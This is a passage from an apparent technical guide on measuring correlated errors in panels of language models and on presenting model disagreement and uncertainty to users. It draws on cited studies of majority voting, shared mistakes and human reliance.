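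*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more detailed version of this method. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated pairs that divided those people as harder. If the models' votes had been independent within each of three levels of difficulty, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three.

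But people's disagreements may be a poor guide to what models find hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) estimated difficulty from 72 models' answers to a multiple-choice exam. Once they accounted for this difficulty, most of the apparent correlation between the models' errors disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

If the correlation between models' errors disappears after adjusting for question difficulty, that doesn't show that the models err independently. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked unrelated because the method classed any question all the models missed as hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a detailed enough description of difficulty can account for any pattern of shared errors. Evaluators should therefore estimate difficulty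 using models that are as varied as possible, and report the result with and without the adjustment.

The unadjusted count is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer, because a wrong answer misleads them whatever caused it. The adjusted count is more useful for deciding what to fix. If the same questions are hard for every available model, replacing one model in the panel will probably not help much.

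### False agreement between two models

For two models, the rate of shared errors depends on how often each is wrong and how strongly their errors are correlated. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates and b the share of questions on which both models are wrong. The correlation between their errors is

ρ = (b − p₁p₂)/√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The top of the fraction is the overlap beyond what independent errors would produce, and the bottom puts it on the usual scale for correlations. Rearranging gives

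b = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues apply this formula to false claims that two models each accept or reject. Both models are wrong when they accept the same false claim, so b is the rate of false agreement.

If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The first model alone is wrong on another 6.3%, so disagreement between the models reveals 63% of its errors.

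| Error correlation (each model wrong 10% of the time) | Both wrong | Share of one model's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Disagreement between models reveals more errors when a question has several possible wrong answers, because two models that are both wrong may choose different ones. In the example, if they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the share of questions on which they agree on a wrong answer falls from 3.7% to 2.2%, and disagreement reveals 78% of the first model's errors.

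A checker whose errors are less correlated with the first model's can still be worse if it is wrong more often. Replacing the second model with one that is wrong 20% of the time but has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first would raise the share of questions that both get wrong from 3.7% to 4.4%.

The three models in the invented panel form three pairs, which makes 3,000 comparisons over the 1,000 questions. Both models are wrong in 345 comparisons (11.5%), and they give the same wrong answer in 165 of those (48%). If the three models are equally accurate, an overlap of 11.5% corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.46.

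### How often real models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes using existing answers from two leaderboards. Stanford University's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The other, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

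When both models were wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, coming from the same company raised the matching rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. This may be because a strong model's remaining errors are concentrated on questions with a very tempting wrong answer.

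Models may also appear to share a mistake because the answer key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every readable answer was the same option and the key gave a different one. An independent analysis had found faulty labels at roughly the same rate in the same test. An evaluator should therefore recheck the key on every unanimous "error" before counting it as a shared mistake. Faulty keys probably don't explain all shared mistakes, though. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

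Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even more overlap among 15 models that answered 305 questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The ten hardest questions suggest several causes. Some asked about a document that the prompt did not include, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that may have been too recent for the models' training data. Another had a contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". The models also tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above".

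*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 yes-or-no events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, but this figure is hard to interpret because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so the same outcome enters both models' errors. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have identical errors and a correlation of 1, even though neither had made any particular mistake. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove this effect. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

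### What extra votes add

Kohli calculates a panel's number of effective votes, or how many independent votes it is worth, with the formula used earlier for repeated answers. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The invented panel's three models are worth about 1.6.

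Asking the nine judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced their effective votes to 1.94. People did better on the same task, where ten human labels were equivalent to an estimated 5.8 independent ones. The experiment counts a judge as wrong whenever it differs from the majority of the 100 people, which is a weakness because some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. However, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

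With so few effective votes, a majority often does no better than the best model on the panel.

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, from Manrique and colleagues | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), from Kohli | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs from another source (SNLI), from Kohli | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation, from Kohli | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
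| Choosing the better of two replies, from Kohli | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison favors the best single model because the researchers used the same answers to identify it and to compare it with the vote. A developer has to choose a model in advance, and the 15 models in the Colombian test had a mean accuracy of 74.6%, almost ten percentage points below the vote. But if 15 models of that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

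At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to extract them. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Weighting the votes doesn't help much either. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight and estimating each judge's typical errors. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote by judges whose errors were independent.

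### Counting the questions that every model misses

A system that returns one of its models' answers cannot be right when every model is wrong. This limits the invented system's accuracy to 92.5%, however well the system votes or routes questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this limit for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

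The correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often all the models are wrong on the same question. Suppose three models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and each pair is wrong together on 20. The number of questions that all three get wrong could then be anywhere from 0 to 20.

| Questions (invented data) | Shared failures in one place | Shared failures spread out |
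|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 60 |
| Exactly one wrong | 240 | 180 |

Both panels have the same error rates and the same correlation of 0.11 between every pair of models, but one has 20 questions that no model can answer and the other has none. Chen estimated the all-wrong rate from the correlations between the 67 models and got about 2.3%, less than half the real figure. The underestimate grew with panel size. Kohli also calculates the number of effective votes from pairs, so it has the same weakness. An evaluator should therefore always count the questions that every model misses.

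The format of the questions matters too. On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found no multiple-choice question that every model missed. After removing the options from 79 of the questions and asking for written answers, Chen found that every model was wrong on 10 of them, or 12.7%. With four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to pick the right letter by luck. A panel that will answer in free text therefore needs a free-text test. (Five language models marked the written answers, so the 12.7% could include some marking errors.)

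### Choosing models from different families

The obvious way to reduce shared errors is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, on five sets of true and false claims. They applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to get its true-or-false verdict on each claim.

The average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families had a lower correlation (0.35 compared with 0.42) but accepted a slightly higher share of false claims (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

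The formula for two models explains why a lower correlation changed so little. About half of the false agreement came from p₁p₂, the overlap that independent errors would produce, which using models from different families does not reduce. The researchers estimated that the lower correlation reduced false agreement by about one percentage point. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so an evaluator will learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

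Other evidence also suggests that a model's family is a weak guide to which models share mistakes. Among Kohli's nine judges, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

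Using different models still helps if they are about equally accurate. In one of Chen's comparisons, three models of similar accuracy scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three answers from the best single model. When the models were not matched for accuracy, majority votes among three models scored below their best member, by an average of 10 points on hard questions and 2 points on easier ones.

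### A lower bound that needs no answer key

Counting shared errors normally requires the correct answers, which a developer may not have for users' questions. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to prove, without any of those answers, that two models share at least some errors.

The evaluator writes pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, so it must have accepted a false claim. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

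Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so their false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim. An evaluator without the answers can see those 6 contradictions and conclude that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the evaluator can't tell their verdicts from correct ones.

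The method can't provide a useful upper limit. If the true and false claims in those 4 pairs swapped places, the models would give the same verdicts, but all of those verdicts would be right. Adding more unmarked pairs would not fix this.

In practice, the bound can miss many of the errors that models share. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, depending on the dataset, but the bound could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were. These figures account for some models' tendency to say "yes" to almost anything, which would otherwise produce many easy contradictions.

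A low bound is not evidence that the models are safe to combine, because models trained to answer consistently will rarely contradict themselves, even when they share a false belief. The claims in each pair also have to be incompatible, because if both are true, two models that accept both have made no mistake.

An evaluator could use the method on a panel that answers open questions by turning a unanimous answer into two claims, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". If all three models accepted both, that would prove they share an error. But the error would be in how the models judge claims, and the original answer might still be right.

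### What disagreement can still do

When models' errors are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, but it is still useful. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the sentence pairs on which they were unanimous and 63.1% of the rest. Their votes, like the disagreement scores described earlier, therefore helped to rank answers by reliability, even though the panel was equivalent to barely two independent votes. But nine independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers, rather than 9.1%.

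Agreement across models can also be better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement within one model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, one model wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and the system selected one using either that model's most common answer or the most common answer across a panel of four models. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, using the panel raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. On GPQA, the gain was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

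The same paper gives a formula for how often all the models will agree on one wrong answer. The formula multiplies the chance that they are all wrong by the chance that they all choose the most popular wrong answer. The measured rate was zero on two sets of mathematics competition problems, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that fail are less likely to give the same one.

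The 14.3% may be too high. The panel got only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, although one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% on a sample of the same test in Chen's experiments. A problem with the prompts or the marking could have made the models appear to share mistakes.

### Checking unanimous answers

A vote can't reveal an error when all the models give the same wrong answer, so finding these errors requires evidence from outside the panel. The simplest check is to compare a random sample of unanimous answers with reliable sources. If the true error rate is about 5%, a sample of 200 will estimate it to within about 3 percentage points.

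*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) reports a check of four systems that searched companies' annual reports for debt covenants, the conditions that lenders attach to loans. Other language models read 420 of the reports in full. They found a financial threshold in 138 of 140 reports where all four systems had reported one. About 5% of the reports where all four had reported none also contained one. The systems missed these thresholds because they shared rules, such as which passages to select and which numbers to extract. A fifth model with the same rules would probably have missed them too. An evaluator should therefore sample unanimous "yes" and "no" answers separately, and give the checkers the full source rather than the passages that the panel saw.

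A system can also check sources before it answers. In Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), five small models answered 1,000 questions and cited passages for their answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked whether each passage supported the answer. The system started with the majority answer and switched only if a cited passage supported a different one. This raised accuracy from 77.1% to 85.0%, although part of the gain came from breaking tied votes differently.

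On questions that some models got right and others got wrong, the source check corrected 91 answers and made 12 of the vote's correct answers wrong. Those 12 were 3.2% of the vote's correct answers on these questions, but the true rate could have been as high as 5.5%, above the 5% limit that Grainulation had set in advance. A revised rule kept the starting answer if it already had support. With a different set of models on the same questions, it corrected 73 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong.

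This method can only switch between answers the models have given, so it would not correct any of the invented system's 35 unanimous errors. It could still help if the system abstained whenever no source supported a unanimous answer. But a passage can support a false answer, and models that read the same unreliable page may all cite it.

Another option is to look for evidence against the answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested this on medical questions, using eight answers per question from a single model. On one exam, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. The system then searched for documents that supported other answers, showed them to the model and asked it to reconsider. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, while right answers changed 3.3% to 5.5%.

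If 20% of the invented panel's wrong answers and 4% of its right ones changed, the check would flag about 34 of the 700 unanimous answers. About 7 of those 34 would be wrong, which is about four times the error rate for all unanimous answers, but the check would miss the other 28 of the 35 errors. The test used a small model's repeated answers, so the check might work better or worse on a panel of different models.

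The models' confidence could help a developer decide which unanimous answers to check first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by the confidence of the less certain of the two classifiers. With one type of classifier, 23% of the claims in the least certain tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A developer with a limited budget for human review could first send reviewers the answers on which the models disagree, then the unanimous answers with the lowest confidence, along with a small random sample of the rest to catch errors that all the models make confidently.

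## Showing uncertainty and disagreement to users

Someone reviewing a panel's answers can see every vote and score, but a user usually sees only a few sentences. If a system calculates a confidence of 30% and then writes "The permit costs £40", the user gets the wrong impression of how sure the system is, however good the calculation was. The evaluator therefore has to test the final text separately from the confidence score.

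### Checking the wording

The evaluator can check whether the wording matches the internal score by showing the text to readers who haven't seen the score and asking them how likely the answer is to be right. The evaluator then scores each reader's estimate the same way as any other confidence estimate.

Suppose the recalibrated invented system has a confidence of 95% in unanimous answers, 70% in two-against-one answers and 30% when all three models differ, exactly matching its accuracy. But it writes every answer as a flat statement, and readers give each one a 90% chance of being right. Their estimates are off by 5, 20 and 60 points, for an ECE of 13.5 points. Their AUROC is 0.5 because every answer sounds equally certain, while the confidences the system doesn't show them have an AUROC of 0.82.

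If the system hedges, the evaluator should also test each phrase on readers. A developer might use "probably" for the 70% answers, but if readers take it to mean 85%, they will be 15 points overconfident even though the system uses the word consistently. The average can also hide misunderstanding, since if half the readers take "probably" to mean 50% and half take it to mean 90%, the average is 70% but nobody has understood it as intended. Small changes in phrasing may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

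To measure disclosure of disagreement, the evaluator counts how many splits the final text mentions. If the invented system's text mentions 60 of its 300 splits, it discloses 20%. The evaluator should also count the unanimous questions on which the text reports a conflict that didn't happen, and check that the text describes the majority and minority answers correctly. These checks matter most for merging systems, because they rewrite the models' answers.

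### What readers infer from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. The table gives the results for 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

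| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they were also too confident in the models.

For the other 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty, as they should be. Their confidence also rose with length, although long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. A system that merges several models' answers may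 write more than a single model would, and the extra length alone could make users more confident.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved, but the accuracy of their own answers did not. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The better wording helped people see which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to correct them. Doubt is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or leave the decision to an expert, so a test of wording should give participants both options.

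### Forms of warning

Suppose a user asks what a parking permit costs, and two models on the panel answer £40 while the third answers £60. The system could warn the user in several ways.

| Form | Example | What the user learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "£40 (70% confident)" | How often such answers are right, if the system is calibrated | An unreliable score looks exact |
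| Hedged wording | "It's probably £40" | There is some doubt | Readers may disagree about what "probably" means |
| Vote count | "Two of three models answered £40" | How the panel divided | Readers may treat the votes as independent |
| Rival answers with reasons | "£40 at the standard rate, but one model gave £60, citing a recent increase" | What the disagreement is about | A poorly supported answer may look as good as the other |
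| Plain abstention | "I can't answer that reliably" | Not to rely on the system | It hides an answer that may well be right |
| Abstention with a next step | "I'm not sure. Check the charges on the council's website" | Where to look | The user may not check, or the source may be out of date |

False balance is a particular danger when a system lists rival answers without showing how many models gave each. A user who picks one of them at random will usually do worse than one who takes the majority answer.

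Showing the vote count helps, but "three out of three" can sound certain even though 5% of the invented system's unanimous answers are wrong. A better warning would also include how often the panel is right when its votes fall that way: "Two of the three models answered £40. When they split like this, the majority is right about 70% of the time."

Sasahara and colleagues advise keeping a minority answer visible if it identifies a potentially serious risk. For example, if only one of three models flags a dangerous drug interaction, the user should still see the warning, though the text can make clear that it is a minority view.

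Showing users more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or red shading on the less certain words. The shading raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The diagram reduced how often people opened a link to check the answer, from 56% to 32%. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. The researchers did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, so better calibrated scores might have helped more.

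*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found more promising results from showing people rival answers with reasons. On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. So people benefited mostly by adopting the model's right answers, not by catching its mistakes. No group saw only the model's top answer, so it isn't clear whether adding the second one helped.

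### Measuring reliance

An experiment should measure what people decide, not just whether they say they trust the system. The main measures are:

- accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right
- over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people follow
- under-reliance, the share of right advice that people reject
- time spent on each decision, along with any searches or links opened.

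*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy alone can mislead. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. The model assessed each car from its photographs, from its written details and from both together. Some people saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw the two separate verdicts. Half of each group also got explanations.

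| | Combined verdict only | All verdicts, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People who saw everything were more accurate, but they also followed more of the wrong advice. Their accuracy rose because they followed the advice more often and three-quarters of it was right. If they had followed all of it, their accuracy would have been higher still, at 75%.

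If people answer once before seeing the advice, the evaluator can also measure how often they correct their own mistakes and how often they give up right answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted the right answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (95% interval 51% to 78%), so even these experts gave up a right answer about a third of the time.

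These measures need an extra rule for a panel, because its models may give conflicting advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) counts a person as relying on the panel if they follow its majority. An evaluator should also record when someone chooses the minority answer, since it is sometimes correct.

### Advice from several models

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to panels of one, three or five AI advisers. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each judged 50 cases, predicting a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered before and after seeing the advice. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons for their advice.

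People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers did not improve decisions further. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel switched to the majority's answer.

| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
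|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting adviser clearly reduced conformity on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the smaller drop on the income task could be due to chance. After a four-to-one split, people's second answers were more accurate than their first on all three tasks, but after a three-to-two split, accuracy did not change significantly on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this lack of change to confusion, and some participants reported feeling confused when the advisers disagreed.

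Part of the hesitation may have been sensible. If the five advisers had been independent, a four-to-one majority would have been right 92.7% of the time and a three-to-two majority only 70%. The splits also arose from the cases themselves rather than from random assignment, so the three-to-two cases were probably harder.

In the first experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Some, chosen at random, also saw a second opinion from another person. The second opinion reduced over-reliance on the model but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. People also took longer when the second opinion often conflicted with the model.

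In a second experiment, with 516 people, it made little difference whether Lu and colleagues described the second opinion as coming from a person or another AI. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions made less accurate decisions than people who saw none.

The second opinions were often poor, which limits what we can conclude from the results about a good panel. In one group, they agreed with the model only 30% of the time. Since there were two possible answers and the model was right on 75% of the reviews, those second opinions were right at most 55% of the time.

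In contrast, Mishra and colleagues found that showing people the verdicts from the photographs and written details had almost no effect when the two disagreed. When they agreed, showing them made people accept more right advice (80.0% compared with 70.8%) but also more wrong advice (75.0% compared with 62.5%). The experimenters had made the advice equally accurate in both cases, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, but participants had no way to learn this. In most real panels, agreement does predict accuracy. Even so, the result suggests that labelling answers "all models agree" could make users less likely to catch the invented system's 35 unanimous errors.

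### A trial of three responses

None of these experiments compared a single answer, an abstention and a reported split on the same questions. A trial with the invented system could work like this:

1. Choose questions in the proportions that users will meet, including unanimous answers that are wrong. Warnings on some answers may change how much people trust the rest.
2. Randomly assign each person to one version of the system. On a split, the single-answer version returns the system's usual answer, the abstaining version declines, and the reporting version lists the rival answers with the vote count and the panel's record. All three give the same text on unanimous questions.
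3. Let people search for information, then answer or decline. Record their decision and the time they take.
4. Pay them by a scoring rule stated in advance, such as 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining.
5. Compare the average scores, then use the other measures to explain any difference.

The evaluator should deduct something for the time users spend checking answers. When the models disagree, the abstaining version gives no advice to follow, so over-reliance and under-reliance don't apply. In those cases, the evaluator should look at whether users find the answer elsewhere, guess or give up.

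A fourth version could give the system's usual answer with a calibrated percentage. If the reporting version did no better than this one, the rival answers would not be helping users. Sasahara and colleagues suggest testing another version that gives one answer and a confidence level but lets the user open the full panel. They also suggest measuring the effort of reconciling conflicting advice.

The trial can also estimate q, the share of questions on which users can tell which answer is right. Suppose users in the reporting version get 150 of the 200 two-against-one questions right, while the majority answer is right on 140. By the earlier calculation, q is then 25%. At k = 3, that is high enough for reporting to score better than giving the majority answer, but not better than abstaining. Real users will also make mistakes that this calculation leaves out, such as switching from a right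 majority answer to a wrong minority one, so the comparison should use their actual scores.

Detecting small differences between groups requires many participants. Mishra and colleagues had 60 people in each of four groups, with each person making 16 decisions, and calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points between two groups. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about four times as many people, or roughly 235 per group, if their results varied by the same amount.

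Simulated users are so far a poor substitute for people, though they would be quicker to recruit. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to reproduce published rates of human reliance with open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The best model missed the human rates by 22.5 points. The people in the trial should also have roughly the same knowledge of the subject as the system's users.

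### How much to show

One reason to show users less is that extra detail often makes them more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw an AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but did not raise accuracy further. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, but people did not get significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. Showing every disagreement can also make a reliable majority look doubtful, especially with a large panel, where some dissent is normal.

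The case for showing users more than the final answer is strongest when they can check the answers or know the subject well. A system that shows only that answer hides any better answer one of its models gave, along with the evidence an expert would need to notice that the majority had misread the question. On a matter of opinion, combining the models' answers into one would present a contested question as settled.

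For most factual questions, a reasonable starting point is to show one short answer with a confidence level based on the panel's track record, and to let users request the models' separate answers. The short answer should mention disagreement between the models when it gives the user a reason to act differently, such as checking a dose before taking it. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid using agreement to persuade people. They add that this would help only if conflict predicts errors and users know how to respond to it.

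Users who already believe a wrong answer have little reason to request details or a second opinion. Lu and colleagues considered second opinions on request because people can partly tell when an AI is wrong, but warnings about serious harm should appear without a click.
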